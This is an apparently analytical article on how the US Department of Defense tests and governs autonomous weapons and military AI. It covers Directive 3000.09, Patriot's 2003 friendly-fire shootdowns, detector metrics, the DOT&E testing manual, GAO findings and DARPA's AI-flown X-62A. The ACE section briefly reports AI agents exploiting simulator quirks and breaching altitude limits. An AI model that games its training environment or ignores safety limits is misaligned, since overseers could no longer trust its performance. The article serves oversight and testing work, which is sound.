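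Before development, the reviewers only need to see that plans for adequate testing exist. Before fielding, they verify that testers have assessed the weapon's performance under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. A thorough assessment that found poor performance would satisfy the literal wording of this requirement. The reviewers could still reject the weapon, but the directive sets no minimum score that it must meet.

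A later version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating conditions "substantially differ" from those the reviewers approved. The directive does not define "substantially".

### "Minimize the probability and consequences of failures"

The directive's glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, rather than reducing them as far as possible. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, and it includes unacceptable harm to bystanders.

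This definition is sensible, since a weapon that never fires would have no unintended engagements, but it replaces one undefined word with another. The directive lists "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" among the research priorities that the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees, but sets no date for them. The reviewers check that the design minimises failures and that the standard of testing matches the harm an unintended engagement could do.

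A tester can count unintended engagements, but also needs to know what to divide the count by. Shots fired, hours of operation and the number of friendly aircraft passing overhead are all defensible choices, and they can make the same weapon look very different.

### Exemptions and the waiver for urgent need

The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions and unarmed vehicles. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that handles the reviews, said other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

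Other weapons fall under the directive but skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

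The defensive exemptions are reasonable because a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and the navies that use automatic guns against missiles have long experience with them. The directive still requires rigorous testing of these weapons.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", independently of the Barrier Removal Board. The waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules or its requirement for human judgment. But the directive does not define "urgent" or limit how long a waiver lasts, and only the reviewers themselves can request one.

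Congress has imposed some outside scrutiny. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver. The unclassified notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver is expected to last. An earlier act requires annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Basumallik and colleagues recommend another notice whenever a waiver lasts longer than expected.

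### How Patriot shot down friendly aircraft

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows how much these definitions matter. Patriot consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its software classifies objects on the radar as aircraft or various kinds of missile, partly by how they move. In one mode the crew approves each launch, and in another the system fires unless the crew stops it.

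On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

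A British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without warning the aircraft's crew. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so it had little information from other units. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats, not false alarms.

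The next day an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked onto his aircraft, fired at a Patriot radar and damaged it. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired.

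In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, credited Patriot with engaging all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, but identified three main shortcomings. The identification equipment performed poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries were too isolated from the rest of the air-defence network. Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, with crews "trained to trust the system's software", suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with few enemy missiles and some 41,000 allied flights. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

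The kind of war mattered because it affected how often a crew would be right to trust the same software's alarms. To use an invented error rate, suppose the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 100,000 observations and makes a million observations during a war. It would raise ten false alarms. If the enemy fired nine missiles, more than half of the alarms would be false. If the enemy fired 1,000, only about 1 percent would be.

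John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns, blamed "undisciplined automation", by which he meant that designers and users had automated functions without enough regard for the people left to supervise them. He also found that operational tests before the war had shown the software misclassifying objects, and that the Army had not adequately dealt with the problem. In a later paper he argued that people are poor at monitoring a machine for long periods and then intervening at the right moment. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised a similar concern about AI-assisted targeting, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

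### Which clause would have caught the problem?

The directive did not exist in 2003, but its current version probably would not have required senior review of Patriot. A supervised system that defends a base against sudden missile attacks fits the second exemption. A battery that moves with advancing troops fits it less clearly. The exemption depends on how officials intend to use a weapon, and nobody intended Patriot to attack allied aircraft.

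The rest of the directive would still have applied, but the human-judgment clause might not have caught the problem, because a person decided to fire at the Tornado. A reviewer who checked only that the crew could approve or refuse a launch would have passed the system. A better test would have shown crews a mixture of real missiles and misclassified friendly aircraft, given them a minute for each, and counted how many friendly aircraft they spared.

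The clause on realistic environments would have been more useful if testers had interpreted it broadly. It mentions adaptive adversaries, but the missing element was crowded friendly airspace, with faulty identification equipment and broken communications. Making the test harder by adding more enemy missiles would have recreated the war that Patriot's operating method suited.

The clause on failures fits best, since shooting down an ally is plainly an unintended engagement. But whether Patriot's record looks acceptable depends on the denominator. Two of its 11 targets, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. The same two losses were about 0.005 percent of the 41,000 allied flights. The first figure is more relevant to a commander deciding whether to trust the next launch, and the second to a pilot deciding whether to fly.

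No programme could have demonstrated the second figure with live flights. Showing with 90 percent confidence that fewer than one flight in 20,500 ends in a shootdown takes about 47,000 flights without one, by the formula for pass or fail trials. This is more than the allies flew in the war. Testers would have had to separately examine the steps that lead to a shootdown.

### Breaking a mission into testable functions

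The Department of Defense's later *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends this kind of decomposition. It acknowledges that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". Its main method is to divide the mission and the system into parts, test them repeatedly during development, and combine the evidence. It models an autonomous system as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

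For Patriot, observing would include querying an aircraft's identification equipment, orienting would include classifying the aircraft, deciding would mean choosing whether to fire, and acting would mean launching the missile. The table uses invented rates to apply the method to a friendly aircraft flying near a battery.

| Function | What testers count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Friendly aircraft that do not answer the query | 2 in 100 |
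| Classify | Unanswering friendly aircraft that the software labels as missiles | 1 in 200 |
| Decide | Mislabelled aircraft at which the crew fires | 9 in 10 |

Multiplying the three rates gives nine shootdowns per 100,000 passes. If better training and displays reduced the last rate to one in ten, there would be one shootdown per 100,000. As with the drone, only 22 simulator trials without a failure would be needed to show that improvement with 90 percent confidence.

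Multiplying the rates is valid only if testers measure each one under the conditions left by the previous step. For example, an aircraft with failed identification equipment may also be damaged and flying strangely, which would make the software more likely to mislabel it. The testers also need several crews, so that one alert crew does not supply all 22 results. They need to include enough simulated missile attacks to check that the crews haven't stopped firing altogether. If the crews know the simulator session is about false alarms, they will probably be more careful than they would be in a war.

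The guidebook recommends gathering evidence of trustworthiness through simulation, live trials, attacks by a mock enemy and deliberate testing of failures. It also recommends recording how the system reaches its decisions and testing it again after acceptance. Testers can then certify the system for particular tasks and organise their evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

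However, the guidebook is advisory and assigns no responsibilities. It also says that the Pentagon's measures for teams of humans and autonomous systems "are not yet comprehensive or mature", which makes "appropriate levels of human judgment" one of the hardest phrases in the directive to test.

### Is the vagueness a flaw?

The United States chose the word "appropriate" on purpose. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the government argued that the term should be flexible because no single level of human judgment suits every context. A gun that protects a ship from missiles and a drone that hunts for vehicles near a village need different kinds of supervision. Requiring a person to approve every shot could leave the ship defenceless. Nor would it have protected the Tornado's crew, since a person approved the shot at their aircraft. A poor measure can be worse than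 a vague word if officials stop scrutinising a weapon once it has met the measure.

Critics reply that no one can fail the standard because it has no measure. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the directive's definitions need an update.

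Vague standards can work if people can see how officials apply them. Courts have never defined "reasonable care" numerically, but they publish rulings from which later litigants can learn what it requires. The directive has no comparable public record. The Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the policy or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

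The need for flexibility is a convincing argument against a single threshold for all weapons, but a much weaker one against a threshold for an individual weapon. A general number is impossible because weapons differ in what they are, where they will operate and who will supervise them. Once the Pentagon knows these details for a particular weapon, the reviewers could require an acceptance criterion for human judgment before testing begins. This would be a small change, because the directive could keep the word "appropriate" and its list for the first review already includes test plans.

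### The ordered revision and the bills in Congress

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), signed on 5 June, the president ordered the Secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if the new version shortened testing or curtailed human judgment (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December.

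Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that a memo of 30 November calls for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027. The command would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts.

The House and Senate drafts of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 both address the directive. The House draft would require an updated policy within a year, including procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force. *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons*, a statement by the advocacy group ARI, criticises the House for not strengthening the requirements for human oversight.

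The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has lacked a clear definition. But the draft adds features that a tester could check, such as a way for operators to stop an attack, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. It would also write the review process into law and set up a central record of failures and near misses. DOT&E would have to ensure that the weapons work as anticipated, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft does not directly address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

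Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would replace "appropriate levels" with a designated commander's "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". That phrase is stronger but also lacks a measure. Another clause is much closer to an acceptance criterion. If an unmanned weapon loses communications, it must not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. A tester can cut the link, show the weapon a new target and see whether it fires. The 2012 directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, but the 2023 revision dropped it.

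Congress had not settled the matter by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged it to include robust safeguards in the final defence bill.

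## The five ethical principles and the manual for testing AI

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so it doesn't cover a model that searches satellite images for missile launchers. The Pentagon's five ethical principles cover both kinds of system. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Since December 2024, a testing manual has required operational testers to evaluate AI-enabled systems against all five. The manual lists measures for "reliable" but offers little more than a definition of "responsible" or "equitable", and it sets no thresholds for any of them.

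### From five words to 64 tasks

The Defense Innovation Board (DIB), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, recommended the five words in 2019. Its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* presents them as shorthand for longer statements. The Secretary of Defense adopted the principles in February 2020. The list below paraphrases the official wording, which appears in the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* and in *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by AQMeN, a British research network.

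- Responsible: staff exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with methods, data sources and documentation that they can audit.
- Reliable: the AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
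- Governable: the AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

Most of these statements describe what the department will do, not how well a system must perform. The definition of "reliable", for example, commits the department to testing but doesn't specify a result, so an image classifier that testers examined thoroughly and found to be inaccurate could still literally meet it.

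In a May 2021 memorandum, the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the principles and added six "foundational tenets" for putting them into practice. *Pentagon Launches Strategy for Responsible AI Implementation* (Edwards, 2022) lists them as governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem and the AI workforce. A June 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 tasks, called lines of effort, and assigned these to offices across the Pentagon, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026.

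Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged that the five principles had improved the Pentagon's thinking but were "not sufficient" for implementing responsible AI from development to operations. It considered standard definitions one of the first things the Pentagon needed. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) manages a Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of assessments, tools and documents for tracking how well a project follows the principles.

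### What the manual does with each word

DOT&E issued Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 on 9 December 2024, together with the instruction on operational testing and the manual on test plans. Manual 5000.101 concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, and excludes generative AI. Testers must consider the five principles when they evaluate whether a system is effective and suitable, and each programme's test plan must "document and demonstrate alignment" with them. For specifics on both requirements, the manual refers readers to the toolkit.

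| Principle | What the manual gives testers | Can they measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | A definition | No measure |
| Equitable | A definition, and bias as one of the things they may track | No specific measure |
| Traceable | Model and data cards, access to training data, records of versions | They can check that the documents exist |
| Reliable | Accuracy, precision, recall, response time | Yes, but without thresholds |
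| Governable | Alerts, ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version | They can try out these functions |

Some definitions changed between 2020 and 2024. The manual defines "equitable" AI as fair and unbiased, which describes the system itself, whereas the original principle committed the department only to taking steps against bias. "Reliable" now includes consistent and accurate outputs. These changes make both principles easier to test. The definition of "responsible" became less clear. It now covers "AI capabilities and DoD personnel" that exercise appropriate judgment and care "in a responsible manner", which is circular. It also omits the original statement that people remain responsible for the AI.

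The manual leaves the remaining choices to each programme. A working group of testers and other specialists helps choose the performance measures, and the required values come from the programme's own requirements process. This is reasonable, because errors are far more tolerable in a model that predicts when truck engines will fail than in one that picks targets. But if a programme's requirement for its model is vague, the manual provides no default threshold.

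### Test data that developers have not seen

The manual's most useful contribution may be its rules for separating data into four sets. Developers use the first to train the model and the second, the validation set, to adjust it. Developers and testers share the third, which is used to check the finished model. Only testers have access to the fourth, the independent test set, which cannot contain any example from the other three.

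Testers need to withhold data because developers could otherwise pick a version that scored well by luck. In a hypothetical case, a developer builds 20 versions of a classifier, each of which is right 90 percent of the time, and tries them all on the same 100 images. If their errors are independent, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one version gets 95 or more images right. The developer submits that version in good faith, but it would get only about 90 percent of new images right.

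A withheld test set loses its value as testers use it. If they tell the developer which images the model got wrong, the developer can train the next version on those images. The manual partly addresses this by requiring a process for maintaining the set and describing how it should grow. The set may also include synthetic data, such as computer-generated images. These carry the same risk as the F-35's simulator, because a model may do well on generated images of snow and badly on real ones. Test plans must state which data are synthetic.

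Testers also have to decide whether they have enough of the right data. The manual tells the services' test agencies to define criteria for this and gives two examples. One measures how similar the test set is to the training set. This measure needs both an upper and a lower limit, because a model can do well on a very similar test set by memorising the training data, while a very different test set may be irrelevant to the mission. The other checks whether combinations of features in the data match those found where the system will operate.

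Suppose the army's vehicle-spotting drone will encounter five types of vehicle on three kinds of terrain, in three levels of light, with or without netting. These features form 61 possible pairs, such as netting with snow or dusk with forest. A test set could include many images with netting and many with snow but none with both. To prevent such gaps, the army could require at least 50 images of every pair. This criterion would apply to the test set, and the drone could still fail a test that met it.

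For traceability, the manual requires model cards and data cards. A model card briefly describes what a model is for, how it performed under various conditions and what its limits are. A data card describes where a dataset came from and how people collected and labelled it. Testers can easily check that a card exists, but checking that staff have the "appropriate understanding" the principle calls for is harder. They could give a maintenance crew the cards and ask which conditions the model has never encountered.

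The quality of the cards depends on what the developer discloses, so the manual has testers work with programme managers on contract terms that give the government access to training data, model parameters and training methods. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force official told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If the contract does not secure access, testers may be unable to evaluate traceability at all.

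### A detector that is 99 percent accurate and usually wrong

Test plans must include measures "such as accuracy, precision, and recall". Accuracy is the share of all a detector's answers that are correct. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. Recall is the share of real targets it finds. The same detector can score very differently on each.

A hypothetical detector finds 95 percent of targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of other objects. It examines a million objects, of which one in 1,000 is a target.

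| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Other objects | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The detector's recall is 95 percent and its accuracy is 99 percent, but only 950 of its 10,940 alerts are correct, so its precision is about 9 percent. Precision is this low because there are 999 times as many other objects as targets, and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of them. Accuracy is especially misleading here because a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9 percent accurate, and a programme that set a threshold for accuracy alone might prefer it.

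Precision can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of objects in the test. If testers use equal numbers of targets and other objects, this detector's precision is 99 percent. The manual's requirement for operationally representative data would prevent this error if testers applied it to the proportion of targets as well as to terrain and weather.

Whether 9 percent is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. Analysts who spend 30 seconds on each object would need about 8,300 hours to examine all one million objects, but only 91 hours to check the alerts. The detector is very useful to them if they can accept missing 50 targets. An armed drone that attacked every flagged object would hit more than ten other objects for every target.

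A buyer should therefore start from the precision that the mission needs and work backwards to a false-alarm rate, the share of other objects that the detector wrongly flags. If *s* is the share of objects that are targets, the formula is:

maximum false-alarm rate = *s* × recall × (1 − precision) / ((1 − *s*) × precision)

If recall is 95 percent and one object in 1,000 is a target, the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.0106 percent for nine in ten alerts to be correct. That is one false alarm per roughly 9,500 non-target objects. The detector in the example would need to make about 95 times fewer false alarms. The next table shows how much the result depends on how common targets are.

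| Targets among all objects | Precision if 1 in 100 other objects is flagged | Precision if 1 in 9,500 is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 47% |

The operating conditions should therefore include the expected frequency of targets. If targets are ten times rarer than the buyer assumed, even the better detector will be wrong more often than right when it reports a target.

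The buyer should also set thresholds for recall and false alarms together. Most detectors give each object a score and flag those above a cut-off. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more targets, so a developer can meet either threshold alone by moving the cut-off, without improving the model. An acceptance criterion for a detector might read: "On withheld images of the planned operating area, the detector, at a single cut-off, shall find at least 95 percent of targets and wrongly flag no more than one in 9,500 other objects. The army will reject the detector if the test does not demonstrate both with 90 percent confidence."

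This takes at least 45 targets with none missed and about 21,900 other objects with no false alarms, by the formula for trials without a failure. Testers can use a higher proportion of targets than the mission would contain, as long as they report the two rates separately and calculate precision from how often targets are expected in the mission. They also need a rule for what counts as an object. Otherwise, a developer can make the false-alarm rate look much lower by counting every rock and shadow that the detector correctly ignores.

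### What "equitable" could mean for a target detector

The principle on bias applies even to a detector of tanks and missile launchers, because its false alarms can endanger people. Suppose 90 percent of the vehicles that are not targets are in the north of a country, where the detector wrongly flags one in 20,000. In the south, where drivers often fit racks and canvas covers to their trucks, it wrongly flags one in 2,000. The average is about one in 10,500, which meets the threshold, although a southern driver is ten times as likely as a northern one to be mistaken for an enemy.

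A buyer could set a separate false-alarm limit for each region. But fairness might also mean that an alert is equally likely to be correct everywhere, which can conflict with equal false-alarm rates. If targets make up one in 100 vehicles in the north and one in 10,000 in the south, a detector with identical error rates in both regions would be correct in 99 percent of its alerts in the north and 47 percent in the south. Raising the cut-off in the south would narrow this gap, but the detector would then miss more targets there. The manual's definition, "fair and operate in an unbiased manner", does not specify which kind of equality is required. For a weapon, limiting false alarms in each region seems better because it directly limits the risk to each driver.

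### "The existence of confidence"

The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate, among other things, "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", including the user's ability to interpret the system's decisions. Misplaced trust would satisfy a literal reading of this requirement. Soldiers who hear that a detector "finds 95 percent of targets" may easily assume that 95 percent of its alerts are correct. A questionnaire would record their confidence even when only 9 percent of the alerts are correct.

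Testers could instead ask users to estimate, before checking each alert, how likely it is to be correct. If only 9 percent of the alerts are correct, users whose estimates average 80 percent trust the detector far too much, while users whose estimates average 10 percent are right to have little confidence in it.

Other items in the same list are easier to turn into tests. They include the user's ability to predict what the system will do, even outside its normal limits, and to notice and react to unexpected behaviour. For instance, testers could secretly introduce 20 faults during an exercise and record how many the crew notices and how long the crew takes to switch the system off. The switch-off time would also help to measure "governable".

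The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), from the Pentagon's developmental testing office, recommends testing "calibrated trust". This is a better term, and it usually means trust that matches how well a system performs.

### Requirements that testers can afford to check

The guidebook is for government teams that test AI while companies are still developing it. It warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes in the input. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and these generally have no straightforward meaning that an engineer could inspect. Particular tests are therefore hard to generalise from. The guidebook says that software with human-written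 rules does not raise these new difficulties, although the ethical principles apply to it too.

The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development and supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check properties of software. It also recommends that testers consider not only whether a requirement is testable in principle, but also whether they could build a workable test programme for it.

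A requirement to find 99.99 percent of an enemy's new missile launchers is testable in principle. To demonstrate that rate with 90 percent confidence, the detector would have to find about 23,000 launchers without missing one. If the army has 300 independent images of the launcher, a perfect score would support a claim of only 99.2 percent at the same confidence. The buyer would have to lower the threshold, accept less confidence, or use synthetic images and justify them. Testers who join early can raise this problem before the requirement goes into a contract.

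### Monitoring, and the manual's current status

Both the world and the model can change after fielding, so the manual requires each test plan to include a plan for monitoring the system and spotting changes that call for more testing. Testers are to help promptly detect data drift, which happens when the data a system receives start to differ from its training data. The manual also mentions automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

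Monitoring finds false alarms much more easily than missed targets. Analysts who check a detector's alerts will soon learn its precision, but they won't see the targets it missed. In the example, the 50 missed targets are among 989,060 objects that the detector did not flag. An analyst who checked 10,000 of these at random would have only about a 40 percent chance of finding even one. The detector's recall could fall from 95 to 80 percent without anyone noticing, unless the monitoring plan includes known targets, such as the army's own vehicles parked under netting.

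The manual appears to be in force unchanged. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, includes entries up to July 2026 and still shows the manual with its original date and no amendments. But the offices and procedures it depends on have changed. DOT&E, which wrote the manual and approves exceptions for programmes on its oversight list, has lost most of its staff and removed many programmes from that list. In January 2026 the Pentagon replaced its joint process for setting requirements, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. In the same month, the department's AI strategy added a condition to "Responsible AI". GAO reports that the models used should be free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

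### GAO's survey of ten projects

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon between June and August 2025, about six months after the manual took effect, and asked each about one AI project. The ten included the armed services, Special Operations Command and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The projects included target recognition.

Four officials answered that the requirements for their projects were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the other seven expected continuous monitoring. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and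 four had not.

These figures are weak evidence about the Pentagon as a whole. It had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and GAO cautioned that its ten cases do not represent them. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The officials were also reporting on their own projects.

The answer about requirements is hard to interpret. EconoTimes words it differently from NPR, reporting that no requirements matched the tenets in those four cases. This could mean that the projects had no requirements on these subjects, rather than requirements that conflicted with the tenets. Several tenets, including those on governance and the workforce, concern how the Pentagon organises itself, so it isn't clear how a requirement for a target detector could match them. The tenets also aren't binding.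 Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the 2021 document was a memo and "not a department instruction".

Czyz also pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain why three officials did not know about monitoring. A team still collecting training data may not have planned for it yet. But early decisions, such as whether the system records what it did not flag, affect what monitoring is possible later. Officials should at least be able to name the person who will decide on monitoring.

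The survey gives more persuasive evidence that these projects lacked help. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so it was inactive when the manual came out and for at least part of the survey. According to Bot Mutiny, officials from four components told GAO that they ran into problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. The Marine Corps reported that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems. The CDAO division that runs the programme had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks from the 2022 plan were still unfinished in April.

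GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, GAO told NPR. CDAO, which manages the toolkit that the manual relies on, has since become the Super Intelligence Office. Its head promised that existing programmes would continue uninterrupted. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by late November the leadership page on the office's redesigned website listed only the head and his deputy.

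## Trusted autonomy: AI pilots in the X-62A

DOT&E's manual tells testers to look for confidence between users and an AI system. In 2019, five years before the manual came out, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, started its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to try to build fighter pilots' confidence in AI. DARPA (2023) describes the programme's aim as "trusted, scalable, human-level, AI-driven autonomy for air combat". By late 2023, software trained by machine learning had flown a modified F-16 in mock combat against a human pilot in another F-16.

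ACE was a research programme, so no buyer had to accept or reject a final product. But its staff repeatedly had to decide whether the software, which kept changing, was fit for the next step. They also tried to measure trust as a pilot's willingness to leave the machine in control.

### From the simulator to the cockpit

In August 2020, AI agents from eight teams competed in simulated dogfights. The winning agent, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. It took gun shots that a human might avoid for fear of a collision, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. In earlier rounds, Heron's agents had flown below the minimum altitude almost half the time when defending, and the company set out to eliminate this before the final.

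The score showed that the agent could win in the simulator, not that it could fly a real jet safely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that ACE's simulations at first had no rules against overloading the airframe. Engineers added these rules before the live flights.

In February 2021 the programme moved on to simulated fights of two F-16s against one and added a missile. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who then ran ACE, wanted to see whether the agents would respect restrictions meant to stop them hitting friendly aircraft. He also warned that earlier AI had often failed outside the simulator because it relied on quirks of the simulation, as The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights* reported.

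Meanwhile, researchers at the University of Iowa were measuring pilots' trust in AI aboard an L-29, a small jet trainer with sensors in the cockpit. A safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls as the AI directed, so the pilot under study experienced the flight as if the AI were flying. This let the researchers observe pilots under real physical stress before anyone had cleared the software to control an aircraft.

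*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022) describes a live-flight experiment in which nine pilots each managed a mission while an autonomous agent controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, estimated their mental workload and scored their work on the mission. They identified three possible signs of trust: how often a pilot disengaged the autonomy, how much the pilot looked up to check on it, and how hard the pilot was working. These signs agreed with the results of traditional questionnaires.

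A pilot who seldom looks up may have good reason to be relaxed, or may be about to miss a dangerous turn. The researchers acknowledged that they still had to distinguish appropriate trust from too much or too little in their measurements. In a later experiment, partly funded by ACE, Smith and Schnell tested a system for guiding pilots' attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) reports that the system improved task performance, increased trust and reduced workload. Better task performance is desirable, but more trust is desirable only if the autonomy flies well enough to justify it.

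### Flying software that kept changing

ACE's agents first flew a full-sized jet in December 2022. The jet was the X-62A, or VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses to imitate other aircraft and test flight controls. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

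In the 2023 dogfights against crewed F-16s, the agents began with defensive flying and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. The Air Force has classified the results, so the public evidence covers safety but not skill. According to Flying's *DARPA achieves major breakthrough with AI-controlled aircraft*, DARPA said the AI broke no training rules. Compliance with training rules is a more useful standard than "trusted" because an observer can check it against a flight recording.

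Three arrangements made it possible to fly software that nobody could fully predict, and each answered a different acceptance question.

**Safety pilots.** The X-62A carried pilots who could disengage the AI independently of its software, which helped determine whether a particular test flight was safe enough to attempt. They never had to do so during the dogfights, but that is limited evidence about the AI. Even if one unchanged version had flown all 21 flights without an intervention, the pass-or-fail formula would support a claim of only about nine safe flights in ten, at 90 percent confidence.

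**Enforced limits.** The aircraft also has a system of "safety trips", which engineers first proved in the late 1990s. The system monitors more than 200 limits to keep the jet within a safe range, according to The Air Current. Acceptance depended on whether the aircraft would stay within those limits whatever the AI commanded. Testers could therefore concentrate on checking the trips, which stayed the same while the AI changed.

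**Rapid re-clearance.** Each new version of the AI raised the question of whether it needed a fresh airworthiness review. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, the safety trips let updated agents fly within hours without raising airworthiness issues. The team flew some of them in as little as 14 hours, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA*. This speed was useful for acting on pilots' feedback. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, says that pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. Engineers then trained it using the pilots' rule of thumb for a steadier approach, and the company reports that precision and safety improved in later tests.

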